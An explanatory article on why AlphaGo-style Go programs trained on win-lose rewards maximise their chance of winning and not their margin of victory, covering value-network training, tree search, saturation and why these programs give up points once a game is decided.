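# Why win-lose rewards make AlphaGo-style agents maximise winning probability rather than margin of victory

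## How is Go scored, and what are AlphaGo-style programs rewarded for?

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built the program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Experts had expected that to take at least another ten years, according to Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2026). Yet AlphaGo and the programs built on its method often give up points they could have kept and win by very little. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by half a point, which DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis called "the closest margin possible" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*). Hassabis explained that AlphaGo tries to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the size of the win (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo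 barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

### Stones, territory and komi

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and Black starts. Stones do not move, but a player who occupies the last empty point next to an enemy chain (stones of one colour joined along the lines) captures the chain and takes it off the board. Players use their stones to fence off empty points, which become their territory. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass one after the other. The players then remove any stones they agree are dead, meaning the owner could not have saved them from capture.

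Rule sets differ slightly in how they count the final position. DeepMind played its matches under Chinese rules, which score by area. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) defines a player's score under these rules as the size of their territory plus the number of their stones still on the board. The higher score wins. An empty point in a player's territory counts the same as one of their stones on that point, so adding a needless stone there doesn't directly lower their score, but it uses a move they could have made elsewhere.

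Moving first is worth about five to seven points, so White receives a fixed number of extra points, called komi. Chinese rules set komi at 7.5, and the half point prevents ties.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, illustrates the count on a 7×7 board, which has 49 points. To adapt its figures, suppose Black ends with 28 points of area and White with 21. Komi of 7.5 raises White's total to 28.5, so White wins by half a point. If Black had taken one more intersection from White, the areas would have been 29 and 20, White's total would have been 27.5, and Black would have won by 1.5. Each intersection that changes hands moves the margin by two points, which is enough to change the winner here.

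The example also shows why the smallest possible winning margin is half a point. *Go-Go-Go* (2026), a proposal for a version of Go without turns, points out that Go boards have an odd number of intersections and that Chinese scoring gives each of them to one player or the other, so the difference between the two areas is odd. Some positions leave points that belong to nobody, which can make the difference even. With komi at 7.5, White can win by 0.5 and Black's narrowest win is normally 1.5.

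Much of this is settled in the endgame, the last phase, when the players have claimed the large areas and are closing the borders between them. An endgame move may be worth several points or only one. In one of Bläser and Czerner's illustrations, on a 5×5 board without komi, White passes too early, and Black makes another move and wins 13 to 12.

Many games between strong players are never counted, because a player who judges the game lost can resign. These games have a winner but no margin of victory. In October 2015, AlphaGo played its first match against a professional, the European champion Fan Hui. It won all five formal games, one by 2.5 points and four by resignation, so the match result was 5–0. Points did not carry over between games, so a win by fifty would have counted the same as the win by 2.5.

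### How the programs choose a move

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo uses two neural networks to reduce the search. The policy network assigns each legal move in a position a probability of being worth playing, which narrows the choice to a few candidates. The value network estimates the result of the game from a given position, so the program doesn't have to play every line out to the end.

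Monte Carlo tree search uses the two networks to choose a move. From the current position, the program follows one line of play, favouring moves that have led to good results so far, with a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, it evaluates that position and uses the result to update the rating of every move along the path. Each move's rating is the average evaluation of the positions reached through it. After thousands of these passes, the program plays the move it has explored most often.

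In the 2016 program, half of a new position's evaluation came from the value network's estimate and half from a rollout, a fast, partly random game that the program played from that position to the end to see who won. A cruder move-chooser picked the rollout moves in two millionths of a second each, compared with three thousandths for the policy network. Rollouts are older than AlphaGo. Tree search came into Go in 2006, and the programs that Couëtoux and colleagues survey already rated a move by how often the simulated games that included it ended in a win.

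### What each program learned from

For the 2016 AlphaGo, the developers first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it could predict the human player's move 57 percent of the time. They then trained a copy through self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself and each result shifted it towards the winner's moves. This second network beat the first in more than 80 percent of their games. The developers then had it play about 30 million more games, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict who had won.

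AlphaGo's search worked better with the imitative policy network, presumably because human players consider a wider range of moves, so the developers kept that network to suggest candidates. As a result, what AlphaGo had learned from winning and losing affected its play mainly through the value network.

The version that beat Lee Sedol was similar but larger, and its value network learned from fast games that the whole program, including its search, played against itself. Another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017.

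Later the same year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It merged the policy and value networks into one, removed the rollouts, and started from random play. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate of the result closer to the actual winner. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11.

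AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

DeepMind never made its programs available for outsiders to experiment on, and much of the later research relies on reconstructions. The best known is Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers generated its self-play games on their own computers, and its training ran from October 2017 to February 2021. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) treat it as an open-source AlphaGo Zero for all practical purposes.

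### The win-lose reward

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. AlphaGo's reward is zero for every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaGo Zero uses the same rewards, and Leela Zero uses 1 and 0, which only changes the scale. On AlphaGo's scale, a value of −0.8 corresponds to a 10 percent chance of winning, and the 2016 program resigned when the value fell below that.

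The table applies this reward to four ways in which a game on the 7×7 board might end, with komi at 7.5.

| Black's area | White's area | White's total with komi | Result | Reward to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 20 | 27.5 | Black wins by 1.5 | −1 |
| 28 | 21 | 28.5 | White wins by 0.5 | +1 |
| 21 | 28 | 35.5 | White wins by 14.5 | +1 |
| 0 | 49 | 56.5 | White wins by 56.5 | +1 |

The two-point difference between the first and second rows flips the reward, but White's 56-point gain from the second row to the last doesn't change it.

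The training software counts the score to determine who won, then discards the number and keeps only a plus or minus sign for the result. AlphaGo Zero's self-play used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a special version of area scoring, because the ordinary human methods give no clear answer when a game stops with borders still open. In its rollouts, the 2016 program also computed a score at the end of each simulated game and passed back only a win or a loss.

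AlphaGo Zero's training also used wins to choose which network generated the self-play games. A new version replaced the current best only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against it, and winning by larger margins made no difference. Leela Zero kept a similar test, while AlphaZero dropped it and updated a single network continuously.

Points affect the reward only through komi, which sets the boundary between a loss and a win. DeepMind always trained its Go programs with a komi of 7.5. Players usually drop komi in handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones. Silver and colleagues kept it when they tested the 2016 program in such games, because its value network had learned to judge positions only for a komi of 7.5. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), which introduced a rival design, describes the whole AlphaGo family as limited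 because its programs have no information about the score difference and so cannot aim for a particular margin.

A network that predicts winners well must have learned a lot about territory, since territory decides who wins. But it isn't trained to predict the score in points. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a later program that is unusual among self-taught Go programs in also giving some weight to the score.

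In their AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind write that AlphaGo Zero "estimates and optimises the probability of winning". AlphaZero optimises the expected outcome instead, because chess and shogi can end in draws. Go with a fractional komi has no draws, so the two objectives are equivalent there.

### Rules, reward and expectation

Plaat gives the objective of Go as acquiring territory, while Bläser and Czerner say that the player with the highest score wins. Once one player is safely ahead, five more points count as further success under Plaat's description but make no difference under Bläser and Czerner's. The rules, read literally, support the second description, and so did the scoring of the Fan Hui match.

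Like the rules of Go, the training signal depends only on who wins, not on the margin. DeepMind's 2016 paper calls winning "the correct goal" when explaining why training moved on from predicting human moves. That passage does not discuss whether the program should try to win by more.

The rules of Go do not determine what people expect of a strong player. Pasqualini and colleagues observe that human players estimate the score as they play, while AlphaGo-style programs estimate the chance of winning. A person who follows a game by counting points will easily come to read the final count as a measure of how well each side played. *Unraveling Go gaming nature by Ising Hamiltonian and common fate graphs* (2018) describes human players as seeking complete dominance, often neglecting their own weak positions as a result, while AlphaGo only maintained its lead. This is a sweeping opinion, offered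 as a remark on the Lee Sedol match, but it does describe the expectation that AlphaGo's play upset.

AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie shows how different a game can look when judged by its margin and by each player's chance of winning. VentureBeat's headline described AlphaGo as "barely" winning. The American Go Association's report called the game exciting, but noted that the professional commentator Michael Redmond thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on. It also quoted the Go programmer Anders Kierulf, who said it did not seem that Ke "ever had a real chance". Software for studying games now reports both measures. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses an engine that gives Black's chance of winning and expected lead in points separately, whereas AlphaGo's value network estimated only the chance of winning.

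## How does a win-lose reward produce an agent that maximises its chance of winning?

After each game of self-play, AlphaGo Zero labels every position with a number that DeepMind's papers call z. It is +1 if the eventual winner was to move and −1 if the eventual loser was. Training the value network to predict z is enough to make it estimate the chance of winning. The search then uses those estimates to choose moves.

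### What the value network learns

Suppose that the player to move in a position s goes on to win a proportion p of the games that continue from there. The value network outputs a single number v for the position. Training computes the squared error (z − v)² for each game and adjusts the network to make the average error smaller. A win contributes (1 − v)² and a loss contributes (1 + v)², so the average is

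p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)(1 + v)²

Multiplying this out and regrouping the terms gives

(v − (2p − 1))² + 4p(1 − p)

The network's output does not affect 4p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the game is. The other term is zero when v = 2p − 1 and positive for any other v, so the best possible output is 2p − 1.

The number 2p − 1 is also the average of the result z, since p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1. This average, E[z|s], is the expected result given the position s. Minimising squared error always leads a network to predict the average of its targets. Because every result here is +1 or −1, that average is the probability of winning on a different scale, and p = (v + 1)/2 converts it back. For example, a value v of 0.5 means a 75 percent chance of winning.

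Penalties other than squared error can also work. KataGo's network outputs a probability q of winning, and its training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* gives the formula). If the true probability of winning is p, the average penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p.

In practice, almost no position beyond the opening occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from similar positions. If it memorises the results of its training games instead, its outputs are close to +1 or −1 and don't estimate p. Silver and colleagues ran into this problem in 2016 when they trained a value network on all the positions of complete human games. Successive positions differed by only one stone and shared the same result, so the network learned to recognise the game. Its mean squared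 error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. To prevent this, they took only one position from each self-play game, and the two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

### The policy-gradient update in the 2016 AlphaGo

The 2016 program also used z to train a policy network directly. After each game, the training software went back over the moves and changed the network's parameters, ρ, according to the rule

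Δρ ∝ zₜ × ∂ log P(aₜ|sₜ)/∂ρ

P(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the move it played at time t. The derivative is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that move more likely. The update goes in that direction if the player won (z = +1) and in the opposite direction if the player lost (z = −1). Every move in a won game is reinforced, including the bad ones, but over many games the good moves turn up more often in wins.

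If the network plays two moves equally often in a position, and one wins 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the average z is +0.2 after the better move and −0.2 after the worse one. On balance, the updates therefore shift probability to the better move.

The expected result, E[z], is the sum over all possible games of each game's probability multiplied by its z. A game's probability is a product that includes the network's probability for each of its own moves, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per move. The derivative of any probability equals the probability multiplied by the derivative of its logarithm. Differentiating E[z] therefore gives the average of z multiplied by the summed derivatives of the moves' log-probabilities, which is the average update. This means that, on average, each update moves the network in the direction that raises E[z] fastest. Since E[z] is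 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning, the same direction raises the chance of winning fastest.

Silver and colleagues ran 10,000 batches of 128 games this way in one day on 50 graphics processors. Every 500 batches, they added the current version of the network to its pool of opponents. In a second pass, they replaced z with z − v(s), taking v(s) from the value network. In a position with a 90 percent chance of winning, v(s) is 0.8, so a win counts as 0.2 and a loss as −1.8. Subtracting v(s) makes the updates less erratic without changing their average direction, and the network became slightly stronger.

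### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero has no separate policy-gradient stage. Its policy network learns from the search, and the search gets its information about winning from the value network.

For each position s and legal move a, the search keeps a count N(s,a) of how many times it has tried the move and an average Q(s,a) of the values it found beneath it:

Q(s,a) = (1/N(s,a)) × Σ v(s′)

The sum runs over the new positions s′ that the search reached after playing a. Each value describes the prospects of the player to move in s′, so the program reverses its sign where necessary before adding it to the average. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives this procedure line by line. Because of the sign reversal, the search treats each player as picking moves that are good for that player. If a line of play reaches the end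 of the game, the program uses the actual win or loss instead of the network's estimate.

On each pass through the tree, the search follows the move with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(ΣN(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move, ΣN(s,b) is the total number of times the search has tried any move from this position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The second term is the exploration bonus, which shrinks as the search tries the move and slowly grows as it tries others, so a move with a poor early average gets another chance.

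Frankston and Howard illustrate the rule with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one with a 0.6 chance of paying +1 and the other with a 0.4 chance. Their average payouts are 0.2 and −0.2, which is 2p − 1 again. The search keeps trying the worse machine, but that machine's share of the tries falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of tries. If c is 1 and both machines start with equal probability, then once the averages have settled, the formula gives the worse machine about 11 percent of the first 100 tries and 3 percent of the first 1,600, which is the number of search passes AlphaGo Zero used per move in self-play.

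When the search ends, the program chooses according to the visit counts:

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / ΣN(s,b)^(1/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how randomly the program chooses its moves. In self-play, Silver and colleagues set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves, so the program chose each move with probability proportional to its visit count and the games varied. They then set τ close to 0, so the program in effect played the most visited move. That move usually has the highest average value too, but the developers preferred visit counts because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck.

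*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), a paper from DeepMind, proves that the shares of visits approximate the shares y(a) that maximise Σ y(a)Q(s,a) minus a penalty for departing from the policy network's probabilities. This sum is the expected result of picking a move according to the shares, with Q on the 2p − 1 scale. The weight of the penalty falls roughly as 1/√N, so with a long enough search the program comes close to playing whichever move has the highest estimated chance of winning.

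For every position in a self-play game, the program stores the position, the search's move probabilities and the eventual result, (s, π, z). Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(s,a) + c′‖θ‖²

The first term makes v approach 2p − 1. The second is smallest when the policy network's probabilities match the search's, so the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 passes to find. The last term, weighted by c′, keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large, which reduces memorisation.

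The improved network then plays new games, in which its search starts from better move suggestions. The results of those games train the value network to estimate how often this stronger player wins from each kind of position. Silver and colleagues call this a form of policy iteration, an established method that alternates between estimating how well the current way of playing works and using those estimates to improve it. Both steps use the expected result and don't need the score.

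### Why the margin has no influence

Suppose two training runs of AlphaGo Zero start with the same network and use the same random numbers and machine timing. In the second run, altered scoring software reports a different margin for every finished game but the same winner. It might report a half-point win as a 100-point win, and vice versa.

In the first game of both runs, the search uses the same network and the same random numbers. If it reaches the end of a game while looking ahead, it uses only the winner, which is the same in both runs. The move probabilities π are therefore identical, and so are the moves. Both games end in the same position, with the same winner and the same z. This holds for every game in the first batch, so the stored triples (s, π, z) match.

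Training on identical data changes the two networks in identical ways. Only wins count in the matches that decide whether a new network replaces the old one, so the results of those matches are also the same. The second batch of games therefore starts from the same network in both runs, and the same reasoning applies to every later batch. The final programs are identical and would play the same move in any position. Since the margins could have been anything, they had no effect on what the program learned.

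To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned self-play games that were clearly lost by its own estimate, so many games produced no margin of victory. Its developers had it play a tenth of the games to the end anyway, to check that fewer than 5 percent of the resigned games could have been won. The resignation threshold applies to the estimated value, so it too is the same in both runs.

The program still plays for territory when extra points raise p. They often do, partly because a larger lead protects against later mistakes. Points affect its choice of move only as far as they change p, and once the game is decided they may change it very little.

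The argument is weaker for the 2016 AlphaGo. Changing the margins of its self-play games would also have had no effect, for the same reasons. But the policy network that suggested moves to its search had learned from human games, more than a third of them handicap games, and the people who played them may have cared about winning by more points. Any such preference could have influenced the program through P(s,a), the probability that guides the search, although the evaluations themselves came from wins and losses.

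### An example in which the objectives disagree

Suppose that a player has a choice between two moves. Move A leads to a quiet finish, in which the player wins by half a point 95 percent of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. Move B starts a fight. The player wins by 20.5 points 80 percent of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5. (Losing by exactly these amounts would require a few neutral points on the board, but that makes no difference to the comparison.)

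| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Margin after a win | +0.5 | +20.5 |
| Margin after a loss | −0.5 | −10.5 |
| Expected reward | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
| Expected margin | 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 | 16.4 − 2.1 = 14.3 |

An agent that maximises the win-lose reward plays A, and an agent that maximises the expected margin plays B. If B's winning margin were 200.5 points, its expected margin would rise to 158.3, but its expected reward would still be 0.60.

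The search formula shows how strongly AlphaGo Zero's method would favour A. Suppose A and B are the only moves worth considering, the policy network gives each a probability of one half, and c is 1. With Q at 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B, a search of 1,600 passes gives B about 4 percent of the visits. If training then made the policy network's probabilities match those shares exactly, the next search would give B only about 0.3 percent. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each self-play search so that it still explores unlikely moves. B's share would recover if the search began to find that B won more often, but a larger margin of victory would not raise it.

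The example also shows how much risk an agent would accept for more points. The reward-maximising agent switches to B only if B's chance of winning rises above A's 95 percent. The margin-maximising agent would still choose B if B's chance of winning fell to 36 percent, because B would have the higher expected margin, 0.66 points to 0.45. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* raises the same objection to averaging scores inside the search, arguing that a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point, which would make the program weaker. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such choices arise and how well a network can predict scores, which can be tested in experiments with programs trained on points.

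### Which probability is p?

If both players were perfect, the probability of winning, p, would be 0 or 1 in every position. Go has no hidden information or dice, and a fractional komi rules out ties, so one side can always force a win. p falls between 0 and 1 because players make mistakes or vary their moves. The value network therefore estimates the probability of winning for particular players, which in self-play are versions of the program.

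The 2016 value network learned from games that the second policy network played without search, so it estimated the winning chances of a much weaker player than the full program. AlphaGo Zero learned from its most recent 500,000 self-play games, which were generated in rounds of 25,000. A series of recent networks played these games, with random noise in the search and considerable variety in the first 30 moves. AlphaGo Zero's p is therefore roughly the chance that one recent version would beat another from this position, with a little exploration in both sides' play.

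An agent's predicted chance of winning against itself can be far from its chance of beating another opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo. KataGo's value network predicts who will win a self-play game, and its search models the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo would. The attacking programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo, even when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Their most effective strategy led KataGo to let a large ring-shaped group of its stones be captured. The attackers were poor at Go in general and lost to human amateurs.

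From an empty board with a fair komi, KataGo should win about half its games against itself, but its chance of winning against these opponents was below 3 percent. Part of the gap comes from the choice of opponent, since self-play had seldom or never produced games like these. KataGo also blundered in them, so its judgement of the positions was wrong. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, though KataGo's training evidently had not.

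The other limit is error in the estimated chance of winning. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* points out that each game gives the value network only one noisy result, but gives the policy network a separate target for every searched move. In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero had to learn to estimate the chance of winning in an enormous variety of positions from 4.9 million wins and losses.

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, measured errors in the network's value estimates in games small enough for a computer to solve exactly, including Connect Four and the connection game Hex on a 7×7 board. They compared AlphaZero's method with a simpler one that sets each position's target by looking one move ahead and taking the best value the network gives there. The simpler method learned more accurate values, but they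 measured accuracy against the result under perfect play. A network that correctly estimated a 70 percent chance of winning for imperfect players would count as wrong by that standard, so the comparison doesn't isolate errors in estimating p. The same check is also impossible for full-sized Go, which is far too large to solve.

There is some evidence that self-play estimates carry over to other strong players. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's value network on professional human games, where its mean squared error was 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing 50 percent would give an error of 0.25. A network of the same design trained on human amateur games had an error of 0.207, so AlphaGo Zero predicted the professionals' results more accurately even though it had never learned from human games.

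In the choice between A and B, the agent would pick the move less likely to win only if its estimates were wrong by a combined total of at least 15 percentage points. If the true chances were 99.6 and 99.4 percent, a combined error of 0.25 percentage points could reverse the choice, whatever the difference in score.

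## Why does such an agent give up points once the game is decided?

A program that maximises its chance of winning may give up points for three reasons. First, giving up points may raise its chance of winning, for example when it protects a group of stones that was probably safe anyway. Second, losing the points may change its chance of winning by almost nothing. Third, when it is behind, it may try a move that will probably fail and lose even more points, because a quiet move would certainly lose the game.

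Human players use insurance and desperation too. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, strong players in many strategy games prefer simple options when winning and look for complications when losing. Indifference is harder for people to recognise, because someone with two safe moves will normally take the one worth more points.

### Saturation

An S-shaped curve relates the lead in points to the chance of winning. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

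p = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

where m is the expected margin, which is negative for a player who is behind. The table shows what giving up two points costs on this curve.

| Expected margin | Chance of winning | Chance after giving up 2 points | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10.5 | 99.997% | 99.980% | 0.018 |
| +4.5 | 98.9% | 92.4% | 6.5 |
| +2.5 | 92.4% | 62.2% | 30 |
| +0.5 | 62.2% | 18.2% | 44 |
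| −8.5 | 0.020% | 0.003% | 0.018 |

Losing two points lowers the probability of winning about 2,500 times as much for a player who leads by half a point as for one who leads by 10.5. If p is the probability of winning, the slope of its curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even game and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. This flattening is called saturation.

How quickly the curve flattens depends on how much of the game is left. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) multiply the expected margin by a steepness β, which their network estimates separately for each position. If β is 0.3, as it might be when much of the board is still contested, giving up two points from a 10.5-point lead lowers the winning probability by 3.1 percentage points, so a program has a good reason to keep them. In final and nearly final positions on a 7×7 board, their networks gave a β above 5. At that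 steepness, the winning probabilities with and without the two points are so close to 1 that double-precision arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1. Moves that give up points out of indifference should therefore be rare in the middle of a game and common at the end of a one-sided one.

Saturation alone doesn't explain why the agent gives up points. An agent with perfect estimates would still keep the two points at +10.5, because 99.997 percent is more than 99.980 percent. But errors in the value network can easily outweigh this difference of less than 0.02 percentage points.

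Silver and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.177 on professional games. Much of this error was unavoidable, since even someone who knew p exactly would have an average squared error of p(1 − p) when predicting a win or a loss. But even if only a thousandth of it came from mistakes in estimating p, the typical mistake would be √0.000177 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. That is about 75 times the winning probability lost by giving up the two points.

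The 0.177 is an average over all stages of the game, and the errors are probably much smaller once one player is far ahead. Some of the error also cancels when the program compares two moves in the same position, because the resulting boards are nearly identical. But a remaining error of just over 0.018 percentage points is enough to rank the two moves in the wrong order.

The network can hardly learn such a small difference from the results of self-play. On the logistic curve, a player who leads by 10.5 points would lose about 3 games in 100,000, and a player who leads by 8.5 would lose about 20. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games, and those had to cover every kind of position.

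Morandin and colleagues write that AlphaGo-like software plays suboptimally when its chance of winning is very high or very low, because winning probability then no longer separates good moves from bad ones. They compare this to the vanishing-gradient problem in neural networks. Training adjusts a network by following the slope of its error, so the network hardly learns where that slope is close to zero. Similarly, a search that compares moves by winning probability can barely distinguish them where the probability curve is flat. Their program, SAI, avoids this by comparing moves as if the komi were different, which shifts the comparison to a steeper part of the curve.

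AlphaGo Zero's value network also has a vanishing gradient in the literal sense. Its last step is v = tanh(u), where u is the output of the earlier layers. Since p = (v + 1)/2, p = 1/(1 + exp(−2u)), which is the logistic curve again. With a squared-error penalty, the result z of a game changes u in proportion to (z − v)(1 − v²). After a loss, this product is −1 for an even position but about −0.0002 for a position that the network rates at 99.997 percent, so the rare losses from such positions have very little effect on the estimate. KataGo's logarithmic penalty doesn't shrink the correction like this, but winning chances still flatten out at large leads.

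### Avoiding risk when ahead and seeking it when behind

The logistic curve also explains insurance and desperation. Suppose a player leads by 4.5 points and can start a fight that will gain or lose 4 points with equal probability. The fight would leave the expected margin unchanged but lower the chance of winning from 98.9 percent to 81 percent, the average of 99.98 percent at +8.5 and 62 percent at +0.5. If the fight were already under way, the player could insure the lead by giving up two points to end it, which would raise the chance of winning from 81 to 92 percent.

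A player who is behind by 4.5 points has a 1.1 percent chance of winning without the fight and a 19 percent chance with it. If starting the fight meant giving up two points, the chance would still be 3.8 percent, so an agent that maximises its chance of winning would give them up. An agent that maximises its expected margin would not give up the points in either situation.

A program that is far enough behind can also become indifferent to the margin. If its search finds a good answer to every trick it could try, all its moves have a value close to −1, and losing another twenty points makes no difference to its evaluation. Observers are less likely to see this in match games, because programs usually resign first.

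### What decides between tied moves

The search has to choose some move even when the values are equal. Each try lowers a move's exploration bonus, so the totals of Q and bonus gradually even out across the moves. Frankston and Howard use the idea of equal totals to interpret the formula in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* for the shares of visits that the search approaches:

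y(a) = λP(a)/(α − Q(a))

P(a) is the policy network's probability for move a, or its prior. λ is roughly c/√N, where c is the exploration constant and N is the number of search passes. α is whatever makes the shares add up to 1. If every Q is the same, the denominator is the same for every move, so the shares of visits equal the prior probabilities. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* also notes that the search visits moves roughly in proportion to the prior when the values are constant.

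The values don't have to be exactly equal for this to matter. Suppose the policy network gives a 51 percent probability to a slack move, which gives up two points, and 49 percent to a move that keeps them. Let c be 1 and let the search make 1,600 passes, so λ is 0.025. Q runs from −1 to +1, so a difference in Q is twice the difference in winning probability. At a lead of 10.5 points, Q is only 0.00035 lower for the slack move. The slack move gets about 810 visits and the better move about 790, so the program plays the slack move. At a lead of half a point, the difference in Q is 0.88 and the slack move gets about 23 visits.

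This calculation assumes that the search's value estimates are exact. With realistic errors, the ranking of the two moves at +10.5 depends on the errors and the prior, and very little on the two points.

Training doesn't correct the prior in these positions. The policy network learns to match the search's visit counts, but when the values are tied, those counts already match the network's probabilities. Any bias among winning moves can therefore persist. Training can even strengthen the bias if it uses AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities exactly as Silver and colleagues define them. After the first 30 moves of a self-play game, the temperature is close to zero, so nearly all the probability goes to the most visited move. If one move had 810 visits and another had 790, the training target would put almost all the probability on the first.

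The prior still tends to favour larger endgame moves, however, because they often decide close games and the policy network learns to suggest them. Similar borders appear in one-sided games, so this preference probably carries over to some extent. This may be why the programs still play many sensible endgame moves when they no longer need the points. But the network's input is the whole board, so it can play differently when the lead is large, and nothing in its training penalises it for doing so.

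Exploration noise can also affect what the policy network learns. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the noise makes up 25 percent of the prior. If half of that noise falls on one move to which the network gave a prior near zero, the move's prior becomes about 12.5 percent. The move then gets about 200 of the 1,600 visits in a decided position where all moves have the same value, but about 6 in a close position where it would lower Q by 0.88.

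Silver and colleagues rely on the search to overrule bad moves that the noise promotes, but it can do this only if those moves have lower values. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* points out that AlphaZero's policy network learns to predict the extra visits caused by the noise, even though most of the moves that receive them are bad. KataGo removes some of these visits from its training data. Programs normally switch the noise off in matches, so it affects play there only through what the network learned in training.

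### Few lessons from decided games

In AlphaGo Zero's self-play, resignation cut short about nine in ten clearly lost games. If a player would resign at move 150 of a game that would otherwise last 250 moves, the last 100 moves appear in the training data for only about one such game in ten. Both networks therefore train on fewer late positions with large leads, where slack moves reduce the chance of winning the least.

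Pasqualini and colleagues describe a rule that also shortened Leela Zero's self-play games by letting a player stop when passing would already win. They had to drop the rule when they trained a version on points, because a player trying to maximise points should keep playing as long as any are available.

KataGo plays its self-play games to the end, and its developer argues that this gives cleaner and less biased training data than resignation. But once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5 percent for five turns, KataGo searches less and records fewer of the positions, down to about one in ten as the chance approaches zero. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* adds that finishing these games is still useful because KataGo also gives some weight to the score. With a pure win-lose reward, an agent learns much less from the later moves of a decided game, since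 almost all of them lead to the same result.

More data on decided positions would help the value network detect small risks, but it wouldn't make the agent favour a larger margin. The paper's comparison runs didn't test resignation separately, so they don't show how much it contributes to slack play.

The reward is also the same whether a win takes 150 moves or 300, and AlphaGo Zero's self-play allowed games of up to 722. A program that is safely ahead can therefore leave a border open for a long time, or play a pointless move elsewhere while its opponent takes points. KataGo has a tiny bias towards passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score, which slightly shortens the end of the game.

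Many reinforcement-learning systems discount later rewards, which could make slack play more common by giving the agent a stronger preference for speed. If each extra move reduced the reward by 0.1 percent, winning ten moves sooner would be worth about 0.01. At a lead of 10.5 points, keeping two more points raises the expected reward by only 0.00035, so the agent would give them up to win ten moves sooner.

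### Is giving up points a calculated risk?

In March 2016, around the end of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, players on the Go forum Life in 19x19 argued about whether AlphaGo's endgame needed fixing. The thread, *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016), began with a post by yamiyodare, who thought AlphaGo could not distinguish between moves that all gave it a 100 percent chance of winning. Others asked why it needed to, since a win by any margin is enough.

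Bill Spight, a longtime member of the forum, replied that a player who accepts a smaller lead may later make a mistake larger than that lead. A player called mitsun answered that this was surely part of the risk the computer was already calculating and minimising. Spight objected that the probability estimate has its own error, and asked how the program defined that probability.

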